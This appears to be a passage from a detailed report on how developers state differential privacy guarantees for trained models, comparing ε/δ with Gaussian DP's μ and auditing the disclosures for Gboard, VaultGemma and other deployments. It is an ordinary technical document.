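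One reply is that a DP statement always concerns a particular dataset. In their draft, Near and colleagues apply this view to organizations that publish some statistics with differential privacy and others without. The guarantee covers only the protected release, and the unprotected one doesn't weaken it. By this reasoning, "we fine-tuned on customers' emails with ε = 1" is true and useful. But Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to the broader claim that the whole model is private, which this reasoning doesn't support.

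A more practical reply is that private pretraining may produce a much worse model. In results collected by Ponomareva and colleagues, private fine-tuning of a publicly pretrained model reduced its performance by about 3%. Private pretraining reduced performance by 14% for BERT and 34% for T5, although T5 did just as well as usual after ordinary fine-tuning. These figures come from different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. VaultGemma has since shown that a developer can pretrain a billion-parameter model privately, but with a considerable loss of quality.

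A model that repeats an address already on the web can do extra harm, because it can give the address to people who would never have found the page, and can keep doing so after the owner has taken the page down. The reply that repeating public information does no extra harm is therefore the weakest one.

Gboard provides evidence for both sides. McMahan and colleagues cite research showing that keyboard models need real users' text even when a developer has huge amounts of web data, which fits the suspicion that public data is a poor substitute for private data. But their models are small enough to run on a phone, so people can use them without sending messages to a data center.

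In practice the two sides differ little. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend pretraining on public data to improve private models, but they cite Tramèr's group and advise choosing the data carefully, because public datasets can contain private information. Google discloses in its Gboard statement that it pretrained on public data such as C4, a large collection of web text, or on text generated by a large language model. Readers who don't accept that web text is public can therefore still tell which data the guarantee doesn't cover.

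### Accounting and formal values

Privacy accounting gives an upper limit on privacy loss, and some methods give a limit closer to the true loss than others. For a computation with 1,000 steps, each with ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total ε of 10. A more advanced formula gives about 1.8 but adds 10⁻⁶ to δ. If two developers both report ε = 1.8 for this computation, one using the advanced formula and the other simple addition, the second must have added far more noise, and its users are better protected than those of the first.

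The assumptions behind a privacy guarantee matter as much as the training method. The main assumption for DP-SGD is that the program picks each batch at random, and the developer should disclose any way the software departed from this. When Google trains models on phones, it can't pick the phones at random, because a phone takes part only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Google therefore uses a different training method, whose privacy proof relies on limiting how often each phone takes part. A timer on each phone enforces a gap between the rounds it joins.

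These limits explain much of the difference between countries. Brazil had an estimated 16.6 million devices, and each phone took part at most once in one run of 2,000 rounds. Portugal had only about 830,000 devices, and a phone could take part up to six times in 320 rounds. The guarantee covers only phones that stay within the limits, but a phone that breaks them doesn't weaken the protection of the others.

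Google reports the strength of each guarantee both as ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and as ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated DP, a variant that suits Gaussian noise. As with ε, a smaller ρ means a stronger guarantee.

| Launched Gboard model | ε | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 1.234 | 0.022 |
| Indonesian | 2.74 | 0.099 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4 | 0.202 |
| English | 4.84 | 0.29 |
| Spanish (Argentina) | 5.73 | 0.392 |
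| Spanish (rest of Latin America) | 6.84 | 0.54 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 8.19 | 0.749 |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 11.58 | 1.39 |

The second number is useful because ε depends on the choice of δ. In an example from Near and colleagues, a guarantee with ρ = 0.1 is equivalent to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. A developer can therefore report a smaller ε by choosing a larger δ. In their draft, they consider δ = 10⁻⁵ reasonable for most conversions, and at that value the standard formula gives the Mexican model an ε of no more than 9.4. Its ε would then fall below 10, the limit that many developers aim for, without any change to the model. Readers who have ρ can redo the conversion with a different δ.

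Omitting δ can also hide a worse privacy failure. A program that picks one person at random from a million and publishes that person's entire record satisfies the definition for any ε if δ is at least one in a million. Methods based on Gaussian noise don't fail this way, which is another reason to name the method.

Finally, Ponomareva and colleagues ask developers to publish complete code built on standard libraries where they can. A developer who forgets to add the noise can still report the same ε, but an outsider could catch the mistake by reading the code. The researchers hope that secure hardware will one day provide stronger proof of what a company ran.

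### Statements that software writes

Developers can generate some of this statement with TensorFlow Privacy, a Google software library for private training. Its function *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy_statement* takes the number of examples, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, the noise level and δ, and prints a privacy statement. If the developer also enters the maximum number of examples per user, the function can add a guarantee that covers all of a user's examples.

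The function also has an input for whether the developer used microbatching, a shortcut in which the program averages the gradients of several examples before clipping them. One example can then reverse the direction of the clipped average, so its possible effect doubles, as it does under replace-one. The input defaults to yes, which is the cautious choice.

The function does the arithmetic, but it uses only the numbers that the developer typed in. A person still has to establish whether the dataset really respects the limit per user, how many earlier versions the developer trained, and what the model learned in pretraining.

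### NIST's pyramid and privacy hazards

Unlike the checklist, which is for developers describing a trained model, NIST's guidelines are for people evaluating someone else's privacy claim about any kind of data analysis. They also cover more non-mathematical factors than the checklist does. Near and colleagues organize the guidelines around a pyramid of the things a guarantee depends on. In the 2023 draft, ε is at the top and the privacy unit is just below it. The middle and lower parts include the correctness of the algorithms, security, access control, assumptions about who might attack, and data exposure during collection. Each part can protect people only if the parts beneath it hold.

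A company could truthfully complete the whole checklist for a model with ε = 1 per person while keeping the raw data on a server with no password. A buyer who followed the pyramid would also check the server. The pyramid also includes accuracy and bias, which aren't privacy claims but which a buyer needs to know about. Small groups are a particular concern because they tend to stand out in the data and may need more noise.

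The checklist is more specific about machine learning than the pyramid. It has separate entries for tuning, intermediate models and mismatches between the proof and the training software, while the pyramid has no separate level for any of them. A buyer who used only the pyramid might not think to ask how many versions of the model the developer had trained.

Along with the pyramid, the guidelines describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in applying the theory. Several concern comparisons, such as ranking two guarantees by ε when their units or δ values differ. Among the other hazards, the draft advises against writing one's own DP software, because mistakes are easy to make and hard to see, and cautions that a large ε may not provide meaningful privacy. The checklist would also reveal a large ε, but it requires only that the developer report the value.

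The final version of March 2025 keeps the pyramid and the hazards. NIST says the changes made the language more precise, and the publication comes with flow charts and sample code. It still isn't a standard that a product can pass or fail. NIST described the draft as a first step towards a standard that would prescribe settings for every hazard and allow independent certification, so that buyers could rely on a certificate without understanding ε. NIST still listed the lack of standards among the obstacles to using differential privacy when it released the final version.

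## Which number should state the strength of the guarantee?

Kulynych and Honkela (2026) note in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* that researchers and developers almost always give ε at a fixed δ. Both authors belong to a group that wants to replace ε and δ with μ, the single parameter of Gaussian DP. The group's position paper, *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025), shows that reporting ε and δ can make a moderately well-protected model look almost unprotected, and can rank two models in the wrong order. The case for μ is strong for models trained with DP-SGD but weaker for some other methods, and most existing advice on acceptable values is in ε.

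### The conventions for ε and δ

The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest 1/n^1.1, which is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a million patients. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) is less strict and calls δ = 1/N the standard convention. Some researchers prefer a cryptographically negligible value. Two models trained on different datasets will therefore often have different δ values, in which case their ε values aren't directly comparable.

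There is no consensus on ε, but Ponomareva and colleagues call a guarantee strong when ε is at most 1, reasonable for many applications from 1 to 10, and weak or nonexistent above 10. Above 10, they say, the developer may need other evidence, such as attack tests, before releasing the model. In a later guide, on synthetic data, Ponomareva and colleagues call a guarantee above 10 "vacuous" on its own. The three bands assume a privacy unit that covers all of one user's data, so VaultGemma's ε = 2 for a single sequence doesn't automatically count as "reasonable".

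The limit of 10 comes from practice. In theory, the protection it gives looks very weak. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Alice's record is in an addiction clinic's training data. A result that is e^10 (about 22,026) times as likely with her record as without it would raise that estimate to about 96%. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that the formal guarantee weakens as ε grows, and says that the inventors of DP regard values up to 1 as safe.

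Developers accept larger values of ε mainly because small ones reduce accuracy too much. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, an image classifier trained from scratch at ε = 8 was 32.4% accurate, compared with 76.8% for the same classifier trained without DP.

Ponomareva and colleagues also give reasons to think that ε = 10 is safer than it looks. The usual accounting assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model, but most developers release only the last one. Much larger values of ε have also given some protection in experiments. Training at ε = 320 made one extraction attack on language models 15 times less successful, and an ε of one billion noticeably reduced memorisation in another test.

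But extraction is hard, since the attacker has to reconstruct a whole passage from limited knowledge. The attacker in the definition of DP already knows every other record and has to answer only one yes-or-no question. When researchers gave attackers that much knowledge, the attackers did almost as well as ε would predict. The extraction experiments are therefore decent evidence about someone looking for phone numbers, but poor evidence about someone who wants to know whether Alice was a patient.

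Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that large values of ε can also sound worse than they are when a computation has many possible results. In the coin-flip survey about taxes, the answer is truthful 75% of the time, and ε is 1.1. If a survey instead asks for a person's favorite among 3,790 emoji, the same 75% requires an ε of about 9.3. This isn't very reassuring, because an observer with no idea which emoji the person likes goes from a 1 in 3,790 chance of guessing it to a 75% chance, and the larger ε correctly reflects how much that observer has learned.

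### From one pair to a whole curve

The pair also looks so bad for a mathematical reason. A computation with Gaussian noise satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs at once, so a developer who publishes only one leaves out most of what the proof establishes.

The trade-off curve describes the best possible membership inference attack by its two kinds of error. A false alarm is a person the attacker wrongly believes is in the training data, and a missed member is a person in the data whom the attacker overlooks. An attacker can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The curve f(α) gives the lowest achievable rate of missed members when the rate of false alarms is at most α. If a model is perfectly private, no attack can do better than random guessing. An attacker who randomly labels 10% of people as members will miss 90% of the actual members on average, so the curve for a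 perfectly private model is f(α) = 1 − α. A lower curve means weaker privacy.

Gaussian DP compares the attack to a guessing game. The attacker receives one number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centered on 0 if Alice's record was absent from the data and on μ if it was present. The best strategy is to guess "present" whenever the number exceeds a set threshold.

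Write Φ(x) for the probability that a number from the curve centered on 0 falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. To keep false alarms at α, the attacker needs a threshold of Φ⁻¹(1−α). The attacker misses Alice when a number from the curve centered on μ falls below that threshold, which gives the formula:

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) − μ)

At μ = 0 the two bell curves coincide and the attacker can only guess. At μ = 1, an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms finds 26% of members. A training method satisfies Gaussian DP with parameter μ if, at every false-alarm rate, no attack finds a larger share of members than the attacker in this game can.

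A single (ε, δ) pair has a trade-off curve too, made of straight lines:

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)}

Gomez and colleagues apply both formulas to an image classifier that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. It has an accuracy of 81.4% and a guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Its μ is 1.57. Suppose the attacker accepts 10% false alarms:

- **From μ.** The threshold is 1.28, and Φ(1.28 − 1.57) is about 0.39. The attacker misses at least 39% of members and so finds at most 61%.
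- **From the pair.** The last term in the formula is the largest: e^(−8) × (1 − 0.00001 − 0.1), or about 0.0003. The attacker might miss only 0.03% of members and find 99.97%. (Gomez and colleagues print 99.95%.)

Both bounds are true of the same model. A reader who had only the pair would conclude that this attack might succeed against almost everyone. The tighter bound is still weak, since it allows the attacker to find up to six in ten members, but it shows that the model preserves some privacy.

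### The case for μ

Gomez and colleagues set three criteria for a published guarantee. It should be concise, meaning one or two numbers, one of which works as a privacy budget. It should be ordered, so that a lower budget always means a more private model. It should also be accurate for common methods.

They measure accuracy by "regret", the error from replacing the full curve with a summary. A valid summary never makes a model look more private than the proof does, so its curve lies on or below the true one. Regret is the smallest distance κ such that shifting the true curve down by κ and left by κ puts it nowhere above the summary:

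f(α + κ) − κ ≤ f_summary(α), for every α

Gomez and colleagues consider μ an essentially complete description of the guarantee if regret is below 0.01. Below that threshold, μ overstates an attacker's greatest possible advantage (the share of members correctly identified minus the share of non-members wrongly flagged) by at most two percentage points.

The table gives the regret for the CIFAR-10 model and for a simple computation protected with Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharper peak than a bell curve. It includes ρ, the parameter that Google publishes alongside ε for Gboard.

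| Summary | Concise | Ordered | Regret, CIFAR-10 model | Regret, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Yes | No | 0.217 | 0.034 |
| ρ | Yes | Yes | 0.218 | 0.048 |
| μ | Yes | Yes | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| Full curve | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Two models cannot always be ranked by their full curves, because the curves can cross, and then neither model is more private at every false-alarm rate.

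To find μ, a developer follows this procedure:

1. Compute the full curve with open-source accounting software, from the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of steps.
2. Find the smallest μ whose curve is nowhere above the true one. The software's curve consists of straight segments, so only the corners matter. A corner with false-alarm rate α and miss rate β requires a μ of at least Φ⁻¹(1−α) − Φ⁻¹(β), and the largest of these values is the answer.
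3. Calculate the regret, if anyone needs to know how good the fit is.

This takes seconds on an ordinary computer. The group's free software, described on PyPI's *gdpnum* page, needs three inputs. For the CIFAR-10 model, these are a noise level of 9.4, a sampling rate of 0.328 and 2,000 steps, and the software returns μ = 1.5686 and a regret of 0.00102.

As a rule of thumb, DP-SGD has a regret below 0.01 if the noise level σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's σ of about 0.61 is well below that minimum. Google could still publish a valid μ for it, but would have to calculate the regret before treating μ as a complete description of the privacy guarantee.

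Gomez and colleagues answer two common objections. The first is that Gaussian DP is only an approximation for very long training runs. This was a fair criticism of a 2020 formula, which made real models look more private than they were. The new procedure fits μ to a computed curve instead, so any error makes the model look less private. The second objection is that reporting μ with its regret is as awkward as reporting ε with its δ. But μ is a valid bound whatever the regret, whereas an ε can't be compared with anything unless its δ is also given.

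Comparing ε values at different δ can rank two guarantees in the wrong order. Kulynych's blog post about the proposal, *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, compares two computations with Gaussian noise, one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and the other with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Most people would choose the one with ε = 6, but its μ is higher, at 1.31 compared with 1.26. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an attacker could find 51% of members with ε = 6 and 49% with ε = 8, so the computation with the larger ε protects members slightly better.

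### What μ means for an attack

A reader can turn μ into attack success rates without knowing anything else about the model. In this table, the attack rates come from Gomez and colleagues and the ε values from Kulynych and Honkela.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Members found at 0.1% false alarms | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% |
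| 1.5 | 7.1 | 5.6% | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 10 | 14% | 37% | 76% |

These are upper limits for an attacker who knows all the other records, and most real attackers know far less. Even so, the table shows how much a "reasonable" guarantee can allow. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the attacker may find up to three quarters of the members at ε = 10, compared with less than a sixth at ε = 1.

The columns with few false alarms matter most to an attacker who wants to be sure. Suppose a model with μ = 1.57 was trained on the records of 1,000 patients, and the attacker tests a million people. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the attacker finds up to 614 patients but also wrongly accuses about 100,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of the accusations are correct. At a 0.01% rate, the attacker finds at most 16 patients and wrongly accuses about 100 other people. Up to roughly one accusation in seven is correct,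 which is a much more serious threat to those 16 patients.

The same numbers also limit the success of other attacks, such as guessing a fact about somebody or reconstructing a record. For these, the attacker's chance of success without the model takes the place of the false-alarm rate. For example, an attacker has one chance in 10,000 (0.01%) of guessing a four-digit PIN. If the PIN is in the training data, a model with μ = 1 can raise that chance to at most 0.33%, and one with μ = 2 to at most 4.3%.

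The same calculation works for Google's Gboard figures. Gboard's training method adds Gaussian noise and doesn't depend on random sampling, so μ is the square root of 2ρ. For the Brazilian model, ρ = 0.022 gives μ = 0.21, and an attacker who accepts 10% false alarms can find at most 14% of the phones that took part. For the Mexican model, ρ = 1.39 gives μ = 1.67, and the same attacker can find at most 65%.

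### Where μ fits badly

μ is a poor summary of the guarantee given by randomised response, the method behind the tax survey. Gomez and colleagues show that any computation with a given ε and δ = 0 satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)). For the tax survey, where e^ε = 3, this gives μ = 1.35. Under the survey's ε, someone who tries to pick out tax cheats from their answers, and wrongly flags 1% of honest respondents, can find at most 3% of the cheats. The limit implied by μ is 16%. In Gomez and colleagues' example of randomised response, the regret is 0.058, almost six times the threshold.

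Some computations, such as the program that publishes a random person's record, have no finite μ. An attacker who waits for a record to appear never raises a false alarm and occasionally succeeds. This is impossible under a Gaussian curve with any finite μ, where f(0) = 1 means that an attacker who never raises a false alarm never succeeds. For another family of methods, which includes PATE (a way to train a model on the noisy votes of other models), nobody yet knows how to calculate the general curve. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available as well as ε at a fixed δ.

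A reader can't work out μ from an (ε, δ) pair alone, because the same pair can describe either a Gaussian method or one that sometimes publishes a whole record, like the random-record program. Knowing the method helps, but may not be enough to recover the correct μ. A reader who assumed plain Gaussian noise for the CIFAR-10 model would get μ = 1.67 instead of 1.57, because the model's published ε was a little higher than necessary. Older statements that give only a pair will therefore stay hard to interpret unless the developers go back to their training records.

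μ can also put two methods in the wrong order. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, compare Laplace and Gaussian noise that distort a statistic by the same amount on average. Judged by ε, Laplace noise is better, with 1 at δ = 0 against 4.49 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Judged by μ, Gaussian noise is better, with 0.71 against 1.03. In fact it depends on the attacker. At 1% false alarms, the attacker finds at most 2.7% of members with Laplace noise and 5.3% with Gaussian noise. At 25%, the limits are 63% and 51%. The curves cross, so no single number could rank them correctly for every attacker.

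### The case for keeping ε

Cyffers accepts that developers should use tighter methods such as Gaussian DP in their own calculations, but wants them to convert the result to (ε, δ) for publication. The (ε, δ) definition is simple, and many results and tools already use it. Cyffers thinks that only the order of magnitude of ε matters, so a slightly loose conversion does little harm.

This works well enough for a reader who wants to tell ε = 1 from ε = 100, but not for one who needs to estimate a risk, because the gap between 61% and 99.97% is too large.

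Cyffers argues more convincingly that when a measure becomes a target, people find ways to improve the number without improving what it measures. A developer can get a smaller ε by protecting only the labels, or by asking people to trust a central server. For example, if 10,000 phones each add enough noise for a local guarantee of ε = 100, the same noise gives a central guarantee of roughly ε = 1. Switching to μ wouldn't prevent any of this, and a developer could choose too small a privacy unit and report a misleadingly low μ just as easily as a misleadingly low ε.

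An advantage of ε is that it is familiar. In the interviews for *We Need a Standard*, eight experts described ε as a key parameter that directly affects the guarantee, while two said that other measures of privacy loss would make statements more accurate. Existing advice, including the three bands, is also given in ε. Kulynych and Honkela try to translate this advice into μ by matching the worst-case success of attacks. If a policy permits ε = 1 with δ = 0, the equivalent μ is 0.40 for an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms, but 0.23 for one who accepts only 0.001%. The two researchers suggest setting μ to ε/5 as a cautious general rule, or to ε/3 where unlikely events don't matter. These rules are for translating a policy's limit and can't be used to recover a model's μ from its published ε and δ.

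Developers could report a number other than ε without any amendment to the main disclosure rules in the EU and California, which don't require ε. The registry format proposed in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) already lists Gaussian DP among the types of guarantee a developer can enter.

Developers don't have to choose, either. Anyone who has μ can calculate the δ that goes with any ε:

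δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε·Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

The reverse calculation requires knowing the method. For a model trained with DP-SGD, it is therefore sensible to publish μ and its regret, along with ε at a stated δ for readers who are used to ε. This adds two numbers to the statement and takes very little extra work.

So far, the idea has made more progress in research than in published statements. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* was accepted for a 2026 conference on trustworthy machine learning, and *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) uses μ to audit private training because μ approximates DP-SGD's curves well.

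### Reporting attack success instead

A developer could publish the maximum attack rate instead of the parameters: "An attacker who accepts 10% false alarms can find at most 61% of the people in the data." Readers can relate this to a real harm far more easily than ε = 8, but they may mistake the theoretical limit for a test result.

The developer would still have to choose a false-alarm rate, and the limit depends heavily on that choice. For the CIFAR-10 model, the limit is 61% at 10% false alarms but only 22% at 1%. Attack rates also can't be combined when two models learn from the same people, whereas μ values can. Two models with μ = 1 have a combined μ of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. At δ = 10⁻⁵ this corresponds to ε ≈ 6.6, while adding the two ε values gives 8.8.

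Terada and colleagues propose a compromise that expresses the attack rate on the familiar ε scale. At a stated false-alarm rate α, they take the largest share of members that an attacker can find, g, and report the smallest ε with δ = 0 that would allow that share. This ε is the larger of ln(g/α) and ln((1−α)/(1−g)). For the CIFAR-10 model at 10% false alarms, g/α is about 6.1, so the equivalent ε is ln 6.1, or 1.8. At 1% false alarms, the equivalent ε is 3.1. Both are far below the published 8.

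They apply the method to the 2020 US census data used to draw electoral districts, for which the Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. That figure is the sum of separate values for people and housing. Combining the two guarantees before converting them gives 17.44, the total in the Bureau's budget document. Critics took the large ε as a sign of weak protection, and on its own it does allow an attacker near-certain success. But the equivalent ε is 4.25 at 1% false alarms, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. Even these values are not especially reassuring, since an ε of 4.25 still allows an attacker to find about 70% of members at 1% false alarms.

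The weakness of the compromise is that α gives developers the same kind of freedom that δ does now. A developer who wanted a flattering figure for the CIFAR-10 model could quote the equivalent ε at a false-alarm rate of 22%, where it falls to 1.3. Terada and colleagues suggest giving a range instead, which for this model would be 1.8 to 3.1 for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. They also warn that a model with an equivalent ε of 1.8 doesn't necessarily satisfy differential privacy at ε = 1.8. A careless reader of a model card could easily miss that distinction.

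## How complete are the differential privacy statements developers publish?

Google trained VaultGemma entirely with differential privacy (DP) and promotes it on that basis, so it had good reason to write a thorough DP statement. Yet the model card on Hugging Face gives ε and δ but omits the length of the text sequence the guarantee covers, the definition of neighbouring datasets and most of the privacy accounting. Other developers' statements range from thorough technical papers to a remark that ε is "in the hundreds". Disclosure is poor for trained models. The best-known list of DP projects includes four products that depend on them, and only one of the four has a clearly published ε and privacy unit.

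### VaultGemma's model card

The table below checks Google's card, as of July 2026, and the *VaultGemma* technical report against the checklist by Ponomareva and colleagues.

| Checklist item | Model card | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Not stated, though the description implies that Google held the raw data | The same |
| Data accesses | All of pretraining | All of pretraining, plus a non-private tokenizer and tuning runs with no privacy cost given |
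| Output | The model's parameters | The trained model |
| Privacy unit | "Individual examples", with no length | A sequence of 1,024 tokens, with copies counted separately |
| Neighbouring datasets | Missing | Zero-out |
| Accounting | Only the method of sampling batches | Sampling and accounting methods, noise, batch size and number of steps |
| Formal values | ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with none for tuning | The same |
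| Code | Missing | Public libraries for clipping, noise and accounting |

The privacy unit is the most serious omission, because most people would take an "example" to be an article, an email or a web page. The card mentions the number 1,024 only as the maximum length of a user's input. Google's *VaultGemma* product page is more precise, calling the guarantee "sequence-level", but it doesn't give a length. The *VaultGemma* blog post defines a sequence as 1,024 consecutive tokens, and only the technical report explains that two copies of a sequence count as two units.

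A card is a summary, and Google could fairly reply that the rest of the statement is public. But one more sentence would have fixed the worst gap, and the card had room for it, since it includes a paragraph about the chips Google used.

VaultGemma's card does not define neighbouring datasets, so a reader comparing models could not tell from it that a model with ε = 2 under replace-one would have roughly twice VaultGemma's protection.

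Neither document gives a figure for the privacy loss from tuning, although the technical report describes a lot of tuning. The team trained seven models with different learning rates for each combination of model size and relative noise, and five models for different numbers of steps in each configuration. The report doesn't specify what data these runs used. If they used the private data, they probably leaked little, since they influenced VaultGemma only through a few settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Still, Google's statement for its Gboard keyboard models includes a line disclosing that it doesn't account for tuning, and the same line would have been useful here.

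The card also somewhat understates how much quality VaultGemma lost to private training. It says the model "may underperform" non-private models of a similar size. In the technical report, Google's non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scores higher on all seven tests, including 39.75 to VaultGemma's 11.24 on a test of trivia questions.

### What the guarantee means for one person

A reader can use the unit from the technical report to apply the simple group bound to someone whose data fills several sequences. For k sequences, ε becomes 2k and δ grows by a factor of about 7.4 with each extra sequence.

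| Sequences with the person's data | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 13 or more | 26 or more | Above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing |

Five sequences hold around 4,000 words, so for someone who has published a few blog posts, ε is already 10, the top of the range that Ponomareva and colleagues consider reasonable.

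Even someone who wrote little can fall in the lower rows of the table. Google gave better sources more weight by sampling their documents repeatedly, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. A short letter that someone posted once could therefore appear in seven sequences, for which the bound is ε = 14. The software that packs documents into sequences can also split a document between two sequences. If it split all seven copies, the letter would appear in 14 sequences and the bound would guarantee nothing.

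These limits come from the simplest argument, and tighter accounting may give better ones. The technical report gives the noise level, the batch size and the number of steps, so an outsider with accounting software could look for better limits after estimating the number of sequences from the 13 trillion tokens of training data. The card gives none of these inputs. Google could also have limited how often it sampled each document, or published the bound for a document sampled seven times.

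Google explains the guarantee most clearly in the blog post. If a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. This explanation is much more useful to most people than ε and δ, and they can see from it who isn't protected.

"Essentially does not know" is fair for facts that are hard to guess but too optimistic for yes-or-no questions. If a model trained without the sequence would produce a particular ten-digit phone number with a probability of one in ten billion, the guarantee keeps that probability below one in a billion for a model trained with it. But an attacker who thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain sequence was in the data could, in the worst case, become about 45% sure.

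The post also defends the choice of unit, calling the sequence a "natural choice" for this mixture of documents. It says that protecting all of one user's data would be better where it is clear which data belongs to which user. That is usually unclear for web text, so the defense is reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving the unit off the card.

### Where Google claims more than it proved

According to the card, Google used DP "to ensure the model's parameters do not memorize individual training examples". But DP doesn't rule out memorisation, especially of text that appears in many sequences.

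A bigger problem is that the product page advertises "custom models that are private by design" and says VaultGemma "helps ensure privacy compliance". If a hospital fine-tuned VaultGemma on patient notes in the ordinary way, the guarantee would still cover only Google's web text and would not protect the patients. The card is more careful, since it recommends VaultGemma for sensitive fine-tuning where the base model must not add "risks from public pre-training data". A regulator assessing compliance would want to know what the hospital did with the notes, which Google can't know.

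The card also reports that Google's memorisation test found no matches, which Google concludes "strongly validates the effectiveness" of its private training. But the card omits the number of samples (roughly a million), so readers can't tell how rare a leak the test could have detected.

The technical report has better evidence. VaultGemma used the same data as Gemma 2, along with the older architecture and training recipe, and Gemma 2 memorised detectable amounts of its training data. This suggests that private training explains the difference in memorisation, although this is only one kind of test.

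### Other published statements

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher and consultant, has collected public details of DP projects since 2021 and publishes them in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. As of 2 December 2026, the list gives the privacy parameters and privacy unit of 26 projects, counting Apple's several uses as one. Another 15 are in a separate section, mostly because the developer left out some information.

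About 63% of these 41 projects have a basic DP statement. The rate for all uses of DP must be lower, since Desfontaines lists only specific projects and mentions that many other organizations just say they use DP. However, the list is about the right size for what is public, since a survey by Michael Khavkin and Eran Toch, cited in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, found at least 42 deployments in papers and blog posts.

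These are some of the incomplete statements:

| Project | What the developer published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google's text-selection models for Android | ε "in the hundreds" | The exact ε and the privacy unit |
| Google's safety classifier for phones | That it trained on synthetic data made with DP | Everything else |
| Microsoft's suggested replies | ε = 4, δ < 10⁻⁷ | The privacy unit |
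| Apple's learning of popular photo scenes | ε = 1, δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | The privacy unit |
| Spectus's data on movement during a hurricane | ε = 10 | The privacy unit |
| US Census Bureau's data on veterans' jobs | The method, and apparently the unit (a person) | ε and any other parameters |

The first three are the trained models with incomplete statements. A separate Microsoft post suggests that ε = 4 is company policy for private machine learning and covers six months of a user's data, so the suggested replies probably have a defined unit, but it isn't where a reader would look. The fourth trained-model entry, and the only one in the main list, is Gboard's next-word prediction. VaultGemma isn't on the list at all, even though Google has published its parameters and unit. Perhaps a downloadable open model doesn't count as a deployment, or nobody has suggested adding it.

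Some statements that look complete have turned out to be misleading. Google once gave researchers data on people's movements in cities, and the resulting paper reported ε = 0.66 and a very small δ. The guarantee covered only whether a user made a trip between two particular areas, each about 1.3 square kilometers, during one week. The paper didn't state this privacy unit, so readers could easily assume that the guarantee covered everything about a person. Other researchers pointed this out, and Google's team published a clarification.

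OhmConnect, an energy company, shared data from smart meters with an ε that was wrong. The project used only a random 12.4% of the data, which strengthens the guarantee. The guarantee before sampling was ε = 6.8, and the project's paper simply multiplied this by 0.124 to get 0.843. That shortcut is accurate only when ε is small. The correct formula gives:

ε = ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)) ≈ 4.72

With the paper's ε, including one customer's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.3, but the correct value allows a factor of about 112. The guarantee may be even weaker, because the paper also mentions a different sampling method that the formula might not cover, in which case ε goes back to 6.8. Desfontaines could find the mistake only because the paper included the sampling rate and the original ε. If OhmConnect had published just "ε = 0.843", it would have looked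 like one of the strongest guarantees on the list.

The total ε can be hard to work out, as with LinkedIn's hiring statistics. LinkedIn's paper gives an ε of 4.8 for each job change in one report. But LinkedIn publishes the report monthly and each edition covers three months, so every job change appears in three editions, for a total of 14.4. A second report uses the same data with the same ε, which brings the total to 28.8. Desfontaines warns that the paper can be read in other ways, and more careful accounting would probably give a smaller number.

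In other projects, the developer counted the privacy loss from the main computation but not from smaller ones, a gap similar to uncounted tuning. For example, when Facebook published a dataset about links people had shared, it gave an ε for the statistics but not for the DP step that removed rarely shared links.

Units also vary too much between these projects to rank them by ε. In Google's system for finding new words to add to Gboard's vocabulary, the unit is a single word, with ε = 0.32. Each user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, so ε for all of them could reach 19.2. Desfontaines tells readers not to use the list for broad comparisons between organizations. The list also doesn't distinguish guarantees that use replacement from those that use addition and removal.

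### From a blog post to a public registry

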